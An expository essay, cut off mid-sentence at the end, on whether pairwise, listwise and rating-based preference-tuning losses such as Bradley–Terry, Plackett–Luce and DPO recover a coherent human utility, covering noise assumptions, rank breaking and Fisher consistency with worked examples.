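# Whether multi-response preference losses recover a coherent human utility

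## What does a preference loss see, and what might it recover?

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, collect several responses, and ask people, called annotators, which they prefer. An algorithm then looks for scores, one number per response, that fit those judgments. The formula that measures how badly the scores fit is called a loss. Further training pushes the model towards responses with high scores.

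A good fit guarantees only that the scores agree with the annotators' judgments about as well as any scores could. Many papers call the scores rewards, which encourages readers to treat them as utilities, meaning measurements of how much a response is worth to someone. The scores may be a good deal less than that. How much less depends on what annotators supply, on the loss, and on what "recovering" a utility means.

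### What annotators supply

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a method that much later work builds on. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team split every ranking into all its pairs (36 for nine responses) and used the pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so no set of scores could have matched all their judgments. Presumably some of the disagreement came from carelessness and some from differences in taste, but the agreement rate does not show how much came from each.

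Annotators can give feedback other than rankings. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, mention selections, such as the one link a searcher clicks, and partial orders, which leave some pairs undecided. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, put pairs, single-best picks, top-k lists and full rankings into one statistical framework. They complain that many academic studies discard much of this information by scoring a batch of responses and keeping only the highest and the lowest.

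Feedback can also be a rating, a single number for each response. Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7, but used them for evaluation and not to train the reward model. A model can produce ratings too. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt, had a trained model compare all the pairs, and rated each response from 0 to 1 by its average chance of winning.

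The format limits what any loss could reveal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, ratings of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as ratings of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so a loss that uses only the ranking returns the same scores for both. The ratings themselves may not mean much. Duchi and colleagues point to a long line of psychological work on how inconsistently people assign numbers to several objects.

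### From judgments to scores

Fitting scores to comparisons takes a rule that turns scores into probabilities of choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, an annotator prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\sigma(s_A-s_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds that A wins equal A's score minus B's. A therefore has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when it leads by 1, and 88 per cent when it leads by 2.

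*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one set of assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives it with a personal error and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with utilities in place of scores. If it follows a Gaussian, they follow a different formula, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. So a score difference can be read as a utility difference only by assuming a distribution for annotators' errors. Its unit also depends on those errors, because annotators who made smaller errors would produce larger score differences from the same utilities.

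The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Either model yields a loss by the same step, which is to take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the annotators actually did. Number the K responses to a prompt from the annotator's best to the worst, and write $\psi_i$ for the rating of response $i$ where there is one. The standard pairwise, listwise and pointwise losses are then

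$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),$$

$$L_{\text{list}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}},$$

$$L_{\text{point}}=\sum_{i}(s_i-\psi_i)^2.$$

Ouyang and colleagues averaged the pairwise logistic loss over the pairs. The listwise loss is the Plackett–Luce likelihood, and the pointwise loss is ordinary regression on ratings.

The pairwise loss treats the pairs from one ranking as separate pieces of evidence, although one annotator produced them all at once. As a result, when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in training.

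Adding 10 to every score changes the pointwise loss but not the pairwise or listwise losses, which depend only on differences between scores. Comparisons therefore cannot fix a zero point, however many there are. Ouyang and colleagues chose one by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

### From scores to a policy

Scores are a means. What developers want is a policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The usual objective rewards a high expected score and subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this objective has a known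 solution, and that one can read the solution backwards:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

$$\Longrightarrow\quad s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from any score difference. Put the rest into the pairwise logistic loss and the result is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

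$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right),$$

where A is the response the annotator preferred. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward, and it plays the part of the score. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that has become ten times likelier than it was under the reference model has an implicit reward of about 0.23.

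The same substitution works in the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it loses no generality, since any set of scores has an equivalent implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to other losses on the score difference, including the squared loss, which gives IPO, and the hinge loss, which gives SLiC. In each case, the policy that minimises the loss is also the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective with the loss-minimising scores as the reward. Theorems about the scores a comparison loss produces therefore also apply to DPO and its relatives, at least with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to reach the minimum.

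Regression on ratings does not carry over as neatly. Liu and colleagues apply squared error to implicit rewards without subtracting one response's reward from another's, so $Z(x)$ does not cancel. Ratings between 0 and 1 can all be positive, but the implicit rewards of all possible responses cannot, because probabilities that sum to one cannot all exceed the reference model's. This mismatch hardly matters for eight responses out of an astronomical number, but it does matter for a claim about what the loss recovers in the limit.

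### What "recovering a utility" could mean

The minimal goal is to recover, for any two responses, which one more annotators prefer. These majority preferences need not produce a ranking, since they can form a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A stronger requirement is a single ordering of all the responses, from best to worst. Even when the majority preferences form such an ordering, the fitted scores may rank the responses differently. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Suppose A narrowly beats both B and C, with 52.5 per cent of the votes each time, while B beats C with 62 per cent. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison rank B first, at about 0.33, against 0.27 for A and 0 for C. The fit matches each response's total number of wins,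 and B has the most because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

To recover utility differences, the scores must also show how much better one response is than another, so that a gap of 2 represents twice the utility difference of a gap of 1. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions, comparisons contain this information because larger utility differences produce more lopsided votes.

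The targets so far can make sense for a single person. The most demanding target is average utility, which is the mean of a population of annotators' utilities for a response. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses it as the standard for judging a policy that serves many users. The paper describes the usual reward model as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's comparisons, and that user need not resemble the average of the real ones. For example, if three annotators answer without error, and two of them prefer A by 0.1 while the third prefers B by 0.9, then A wins the majority even though B's average utility is higher by (0.9 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.23.

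Averaging utilities also assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's. Gölz and colleagues place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, a reasonable convention that no number of preference comparisons would confirm.

### Which of these a policy needs

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good ones. They would therefore accept any increasing transformation of the true utility. This is plainly right for one common use, in which a system samples, say, twenty responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change which response that is.

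Training a policy with the KL-penalised objective requires the differences between responses' scores, not just their order. Under the optimal policy, the odds of A over B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(s_A-s_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. The two responses are in the same order in both cases, but the resulting policies are very different.

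Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this sort of reasoning into a general test. Ambiguity in the true scores is harmless if every change to them that leaves the data the same also leaves the result one wants to compute the same. The missing zero point passes this test. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal KL-penalised policy. An arbitrary stretching of the scores fails the test, as the odds above show.

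The size of utility differences also matters when a model cannot improve on every prompt at once. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two candidate models on three prompts. The first removes a dangerous medical error from one answer, an improvement worth 100. The second polishes the style of the other two answers, an improvement worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the direction of each preference can always choose the best available model, because the same directions are compatible with opposite trade-offs between prompts.

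Whitfill and Slocum dispute the Bradley–Terry defence that vote shares supply the missing preference strengths. Their argument seems to me the crux of the matter, and an example shows it without the theorem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous advice, so the vote shares are similar even though dangerous advice is much worse than a spelling mistake.

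The vote shares are similar even though the stakes differ. On this view, a vote share measures how reliably people notice a difference. It measures how much the difference matters only under the logistic assumption about error.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to swap one response for the other, and to fit score differences to the stated amounts by squared error. On held-out pairs, these scores predicted the amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than scores from DPO. This is good evidence that log-odds and stated payments are different quantities, but weaker evidence that the payments are the utilities, because the scores were judged by how well they predicted payments.

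A policy that uses one set of probabilities for many people also needs average utility if the aim is to satisfy users on average.

### Target, surrogate and Fisher consistency

Statisticians have a standard way to check whether a loss works, which starts with the error they want to reduce. For pairs of responses, this error, called the target loss, counts how often the scores order a pair differently from the annotator. The target loss is flat except for a jump where the scores are equal, so its slope can't guide training by small adjustments. Developers therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead, such as the pairwise logistic loss.

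A surrogate is Fisher-consistent for a target if driving the surrogate to its minimum also drives the target to its minimum. Duchi and colleagues write $R_\varphi$ for the expected surrogate loss, $R$ for the expected target loss and stars for the lowest attainable values, and require that for every sequence of scoring functions $f_n$,

$$R_\varphi(f_n)\to R_\varphi^{*}\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_n)\to R^{*}.$$

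This has to hold for every distribution of judgments, including those that no Bradley–Terry model could have produced. The definition applies in the population limit, where data are unlimited and scores can take any value.

With two responses the logistic loss passes. Let a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, and let $d=s_A-s_B$. The expected loss and its slope are

$$\ell(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),\qquad \ell'(d)=\sigma(d)-p.$$

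The slope is zero at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds one half, so the majority's choice gets the higher score. Tang and colleagues give the general condition from classification theory that a smooth convex loss on the difference gets the sign right if it slopes downwards at zero. The size of the difference depends on the loss, as the same calculation shows for the three losses they discuss.

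| Surrogate loss | Best difference $d$ | At $p=0.6$ | At $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Squared (IPO) | $2p-1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if $p>\tfrac12$, −1 if $p<\tfrac12$ | 1 | 1 |

All three losses identify which response the majority prefers. The hinge loss does not recover the size of that majority, while the logistic loss gives a score difference that grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

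The argument for two responses fails when there is a third. Three responses form three pairs but have only two free score differences, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The fit can therefore no longer give each pair its own best difference, which is why B outranked A in the three-response example. Duchi and colleagues prove that many common pairwise surrogate losses are inconsistent for ranking.

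Whether a loss is consistent depends on the target. The hinge loss is consistent for the order of two responses but doesn't recover the log-odds between them. The target also matters in the earlier example of three annotators, where two slightly prefer A and one strongly prefers B. The logistic loss puts A ahead by $\log 2$, which minimises the number of misordered judgments but favours the response with the lower average utility. No other loss on those comparisons could reliably pick the response with the higher average utility, because the annotators would have cast the same votes if their preferences had been equally strong, and A would then have had the higher average.

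## If annotators share one utility, do these losses recover it?

Suppose all annotators assign the same utilities to the responses to a prompt and disagree only because each judgment contains random error. If the errors follow the distribution each loss is based on, the pairwise and listwise losses both recover these utilities, up to an additive constant and a choice of unit. Regression on ratings also recovers them if each rating equals the utility plus an error that averages zero.

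### Why the fit finds the utilities

Take one pair. Let annotators prefer A with probability $p$, and let the scores imply a probability $q=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$. The expected logistic loss splits into two parts:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy of the votes, $H(p)$, does not depend on the scores. The KL divergence is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities $u$, the scores $s=u$ make the divergence zero for every pair. Any other scores that do so must give the same difference between the two responses in every pair that annotators compare.

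In the earlier example where B outranked A, the fit could not match all three pairs because their log-odds did not add up. Under the Bradley–Terry model they always add up, so the fit can match every pair exactly. The same argument applies to the Plackett–Luce likelihood, with the probabilities of whole rankings in place of $p$ and $q$.

How often annotators see each pair makes no difference in the limit, because it only changes the weights on terms that are all zero. But a chain of comparisons must link any two responses. Otherwise, one group's scores could all shift by a constant relative to another's without changing the loss. Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason for that restriction. Comparisons across prompts would fix these constants relative to one another, but annotators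 would then have to judge, for example, whether a good recipe for one prompt is better than a good proof for another.

The unit comes from the noise. Suppose an annotator perceives each response's utility with an independent error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale $b$. Sun and colleagues give the resulting choice probability as

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{b}\right).$$

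The votes determine only the ratio of utility differences to the noise scale $b$, and the usual convention sets $b$ to 1. Training a policy on the resulting reward under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(u_A-u_B)/(b\beta)}$, so doubling the annotators' noise has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer can correct for this by tuning $\beta$, as long as $b$ is the same everywhere. If annotators make larger errors on long proofs than on short jokes, no single $\beta$ can correct for both, and a given difference in utility changes the odds less on the proofs.

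### What the pairs encode

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data and assume no utility at all. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a winner and a loser. For a given prompt, let $W_{AB}$ be the frequency of records in which A beats B. The information about preferences is then the share of wins among the records that contain both responses:

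$$\frac{W_{AB}}{W_{AB}+W_{BA}}.$$

They call this the conditional preference distribution, and keep it apart from the comparison distribution, which describes how often each pair occurs. Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce it exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{W_{AB}}{W_{BA}}=\frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

for every pair that occurs. The score is then $\log h$. In practice this means that odds must multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A has to beat C by 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. When no such $h$ exists, as when majorities form a cycle, the fit settles on the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities it can find.

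Pukdee and colleagues then describe a way of generating data that always meets the condition. Draw the winner from one distribution, $p_+(y\mid x)$, and the loser independently from another, $p_-(y\mid x)$. The ratio above becomes

$$\frac{p_+(A\mid x)\,p_-(B\mid x)}{p_+(B\mid x)\,p_-(A\mid x)},$$

which has the required form with $h=p_+/p_-$. The pairwise loss therefore recovers the score

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

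They also prove a converse: for any preference distribution that Bradley–Terry scores can represent, some independent pair of distributions would produce it.

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit is compatible with a shared utility but is not evidence of one, because the model can also perfectly fit data that involve no annotator and no utility. For example, a developer might take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anybody which response is better. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these pairs perfectly, and the score would measure how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. If the strong model wrote longer answers, length would raise the score.

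Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence between winner and loser as a diagnostic, and warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone made the winner by editing the loser. The warning is reasonable, but ordinary Bradley–Terry data also fail the diagnostic. If annotators see two responses drawn at random and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, the joint frequency of a winner and loser is proportional to $e^{s_+}/(e^{s_+}+e^{s_-})$, which does not factor into separate winner and loser terms unless all the scores are equal. Dependence alone therefore does not show that the model is wrong, although independence is sufficient for a particular dataset to fit it.

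### How much data it takes

Pukdee and colleagues find that how quickly a finite dataset approaches the limit depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the true score difference between two responses. The fitted scores order a pair correctly whenever their error in the difference is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough when margins are wide.

The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs pin down scores on the responses that matter at test time. Write $\Delta f$ for the difference that a scoring function $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is

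$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over the functions the model can represent, and the variance is taken within each prompt. A low value means that two functions could nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

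$$\Pr(|\Delta^{*}|\ge k)-\frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\lambda}.$$

Here $\Delta^{*}$ is the true margin, $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ depends on the model's flexibility and falls as the sample grows.

To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback responses, using labels from a separate reward model.

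| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats both safety-focused datasets, which fits the theory. However, four datasets cannot establish much. UltraFeedback is tested on its own kind of prompt, which gives it an advantage, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The paper's simulations, which used 16 artificial items with known scores, give cleaner support. In these simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

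In language-model training, connectivity depends heavily on the reward model. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with over 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, but a typical preference dataset of $N$ responses has only $N/2$, because each response appears in a single comparison. The comparison graph therefore consists of isolated pairs. The reward model's neural network links these pairs by giving similar scores to responses with similar features.

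Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a policy can perform badly when the data cover some responses poorly, even if the preference model is correct. They assume that utility is a linear function of $d$ known features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the fitted scores shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, but only when measured along the feature differences that appear in the data. They construct a problem with four responses in which picking the top-scored one loses at least 0.1 of utility on average, however large $n$ is. If the policy instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of poorly covered responses, they show that the lost utility falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

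### Splitting rankings into pairs

InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs, which statisticians call rank breaking, instead of using the Plackett–Luce likelihood. This seems improper because pairs from the same ranking depend on each other. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

Summing the pairwise losses still recovers the utility differences if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe an annotator who perceives each response's utility once, with an independent Gumbel error, and sorts the responses by perceived utility. The order of A and B depends only on their own utilities and errors, so A ranks above B with probability $\sigma(u_A-u_B)$ whatever else is on the list. Each pair's expected loss is therefore lowest at the true utility difference,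 and so is the sum. The dependence between pairs makes the estimate noisier than the number of pairs would suggest, but doesn't change the value it converges to.

Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that the all-pairs fit recovers the true utilities in the population limit, provided the lists link all the responses. They also show that, with finite data, the fit matches each response's average rank to the average rank that the fitted scores predict.

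Other ways of splitting a ranking can fail. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, showed exactly which ones are consistent for the Plackett–Luce model. A consistent scheme chooses one or more positions and compares the response in each with every response below it. This works because, while A and B are both unranked, the odds of picking A next rather than B are $e^{u_A-u_B}$ whichever other responses are also unranked, so averaging over those other responses preserves the odds.

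Comparing all pairs satisfies the rule, and so does comparing the top response with each of the others. Comparing only the two lowest-ranked responses would also satisfy it, but comparing only the two highest-ranked would not.

An example with three responses shows the damage. Let $e^{u}$ be 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so that A leads B by $\log 2$, or 0.69, and B leads C by the same amount. In 105 rankings the Plackett–Luce model expects 40 of ABC, 24 of BAC, 20 of ACB, 10 of CAB, 6 of BCA and 5 of CBA. Now keep only the first and last response from each ranking. A beats B in the 20 rankings of the form ACB and loses in the 6 of the form BCA. The odds come out at 3.3 to 1, when they should be 2 to 1. Fitting the pairwise logistic loss to each set of pairs gives these limits:

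| Pairs kept from each ranking | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| First against each of the others | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neighbours only | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| First against last only | 1.20 | 0.88 |

When an annotator ranks three responses, A and B end up first and last only if C falls between them, which tends to happen when the annotator perceives a wide gap between A and B. Keeping only first-and-last pairs therefore exaggerates the differences in utility. Keeping only adjacent pairs understates them, because it selects rankings where the gap looked narrow.

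Worse, the first-against-last pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The odds are 20 to 6 for A over B, 24 to 10 for B over C, and 40 to 5 for A over C, and the product of the first two equals the third. A developer who checked the fit would therefore find no problem, and collecting more data would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that first-against-last splitting is inconsistent for a wide class of noise distributions, not just the Gumbel. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, proves that splitting a ranking into neighbouring pairs is also inconsistent under the Plackett–Luce model, unless all the utilities are equal. Tang and Feng criticise training on only the best and worst responses in a batch, which resembles first-against-last splitting. In studies that train this way, a reward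 model scores the responses, so the first theorem applies only to the extent that the scores contain the kind of random error it assumes.

Partial rankings need more care than complete ones. In an example from Khetan and Oh, an annotator ranks *a* above *b* and *d*, *b* above *c*, both *c* and *d* above *e*, and *e* above *f*. This implies 13 pairwise comparisons. The positions of *a*, *e* and *f* are certain, and nothing ranks below *f*, so only six pairs are safe to use, the five with *a* on top and the one with *e* over *f*. Treating all 13 alike can leave an error that never disappears.

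Khetan and Oh also propose weighting each comparison between the response in position $p$ of a list of $\kappa$ and a response ranked below it by $1/(\kappa-p)$, so that each of the annotator's successive choices has the same total weight. With equal weights, as in InstructGPT, the first choice from nine responses counts eight times as much as the last, because it contributes eight pairs and the last contributes one. In simulations with lists of 128 items, of which annotators ranked only the top few, the reweighted estimate was as accurate as full maximum likelihood, and equal weights gave a less accurate one.

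Zhu and colleagues compare equal-weight splitting with the full likelihood of the ranking. Both converge to the true utilities, but the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. The full likelihood also did better in their simulations, which used 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and its advantage was larger with nine. Their guarantees for finite samples favour splitting, because the bound for the full likelihood grows with the length of the list, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

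The advantage of the full likelihood depends on the Plackett–Luce model being right. If it is, the full-likelihood and all-pairs estimates should agree once there are enough data, so a disagreement can be a sign that the model is wrong. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues found that an all-pairs estimator matched maximum likelihood on simulated rankings but did worse on 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They used the maximum-likelihood fit as the truth, so this doesn't show which method was closer to people's tastes. They think the gap arose because the Plackett–Luce model describes the sushi rankings poorly.

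### When only the shape of the noise is wrong

If annotators still share one utility, but the difference between an annotator's two errors is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, they prefer A with probability $\Phi(u_A-u_B)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The developer fits the logistic loss as before. With two responses, the fitted difference is the log-odds of that probability.

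| Utility difference | Share who prefer the better response | Fitted score difference | Score per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.61 | 2.20 |

If the last column were constant, the error would only change the unit of utility, which is harmless. The column is nearly constant for small utility differences, but large differences get scores that are too high. A difference of 3 gets about four times the score of a difference of 1, rather than three times. With $\beta=1$, the policy's odds on the better response are then about five times what they would be with a constant unit of 1.67, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the excess larger.

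The fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in order of utility if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores then reproduce each response's expected number of wins. If one response has higher utility than another, it wins more than half of their comparisons and does better against every other response, so it has more expected wins in total. Under Bradley–Terry, a response has more predicted wins only if its score is higher. This holds for any noise under which a larger utility difference produces a more lopsided vote.

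If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can even get the order of the responses wrong. Let A, B, C and D have utilities 2, 1.9, 1 and 0, and suppose annotators compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. A's fitted lead over D is the sum of two steps of 1 in utility, each worth 1.67 in log-odds, for a total of 3.34. B leads D by 1.9 in a single step, so 97.1 per cent of annotators prefer B to D, which gives log-odds of 3.52. The fit reproduces all three vote shares exactly and puts B above A. A few direct comparisons of A with B would not fix this, since their weight in the loss would be too small.

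If a reward model only needs to get the order of responses right, the noise assumption is harmless for balanced comparisons, but preference datasets seldom have them.

A developer could in principle detect that a loss assumes the wrong noise shape. If A beats B 84.1 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 96.6 per cent of the time under logistic noise and 97.7 per cent under Gaussian noise. Telling those apart at two standard errors would take roughly a thousand votes on each pair, far more than most preference datasets collect.

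The noise distribution also affects which pairs a developer may keep from a ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors, the only consistent scheme is to use all the pairs. Comparing only the top response with each of the others is valid for Gumbel errors but not for Gaussian ones. Using all the pairs gives the correct vote share for each pair, but the developer still needs the Gaussian formula to recover the utilities from those shares.

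Researchers can recover an order without choosing any formula. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) assumes only that a person picks the better of two options more than half the time, with error rates that the researcher need not know. Its estimator selects the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices. The paper proves that this estimate converges to the true preference as randomly drawn pairs accumulate, under technical conditions. The main condition is that small changes to the options can always break a tie. Applied to the four responses above, the same principle would leave A and B unranked, because the votes put A above C, C above D, and B above D, which is compatible with either order of A and B. The logistic fit ranks B above A only because of its assumptions about the errors.

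## Does a pairwise loss put a whole list in the right order?

A pairwise loss does not always put a whole list in the right order. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, every convex pairwise loss of the usual kind misorders some lists of three responses, including some where the majority preferences between pairs all fit one order. Duchi and colleagues proved this for search engines, where the prompt is a query and the responses are web pages. How much it matters for preference tuning depends largely on how evenly annotators' comparisons are spread across the responses.

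### Counting misordered pairs

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the average weight of the judgments that put response $i$ above response $j$. The weight can simply be a number of comparisons. The target loss of Duchi and colleagues adds up the weight of every judgment that the scores contradict:

$$\ell(s)=\sum_{i\neq j}Y_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i<s_j],$$

with a tie charged in one direction only. For a single pair, the cheaper choice is to side with the majority. If the majorities form an order, that order minimises the loss. If they form a cycle, every order contradicts at least one of them, and the best order gives up the cheapest. Suppose A leads B by 30 votes, B leads C by 20, and C leads A by 10. The best order is A, B, C, which overrules only the last majority.

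In a long list many cycles can overlap, and finding which majorities to overrule for the smallest loss becomes very hard. Duchi and colleagues prove that minimising the loss is NP-hard, using the feedback arc set problem, which is to decide whether removing at most $k$ arrows from a network of one-way arrows would leave no cycles. Suppose each arrow from $i$ to $j$ is a judgment of weight 1 that $i$ is better than $j$. For any order of the responses, removing the arrows that point backwards breaks every cycle. An order with a loss of at most $k$ exists exactly when the answer to the feedback arc set problem is yes. A fast way to find the best order would therefore also give a fast way to solve this problem and every problem in the large class called NP.

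Convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, can mostly be minimised in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list. The target loss takes finitely many values, so getting close enough to the minimum of a Fisher-consistent surrogate would produce a best order. Minimising a consistent convex surrogate would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. That is impossible unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

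This argument is about lists of growing length. It has little bearing on InstructGPT's lists of at most nine responses, because a computer could try every order of such a list (at most 362,880). It also doesn't show whether convex losses would do better with an easier target.

In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) rank responses by a score that takes only a few divisions to compute. A response's score is the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of each rival's defeats that the response inflicted. They prove, without any assumption about P and NP, that with three or more responses no convex loss on single comparisons is Fisher-consistent for this ranking.

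The proof uses a cycle in which response 1 always beats 2, 2 always beats 3, and 3 always beats 1. Each response then has a standing of exactly 1, however often each pair is compared. A tiny change to the data could put the standings in any order, so for every order, a consistent loss must have a minimiser at the tie whose scores follow that order or are tied. A convex loss is also minimised at every point between its minimisers, so equal scores must minimise it too. This remains true when almost all the comparisons are between 1 and 2, even though 1 wins every one of those. In the limit, equal scores minimise the loss on that pair alone, so the loss is not consistent even for two responses.

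### Failure where the order is obvious

Cycles might seem to be the whole problem, so Duchi and colleagues also examined populations without any. Write $D_{ij}=Y_{ij}-Y_{ji}$ for the net weight in favour of $i$ over $j$. They call a population low-noise if, whenever $D_{ij}>0$ and $D_{jk}>0$,

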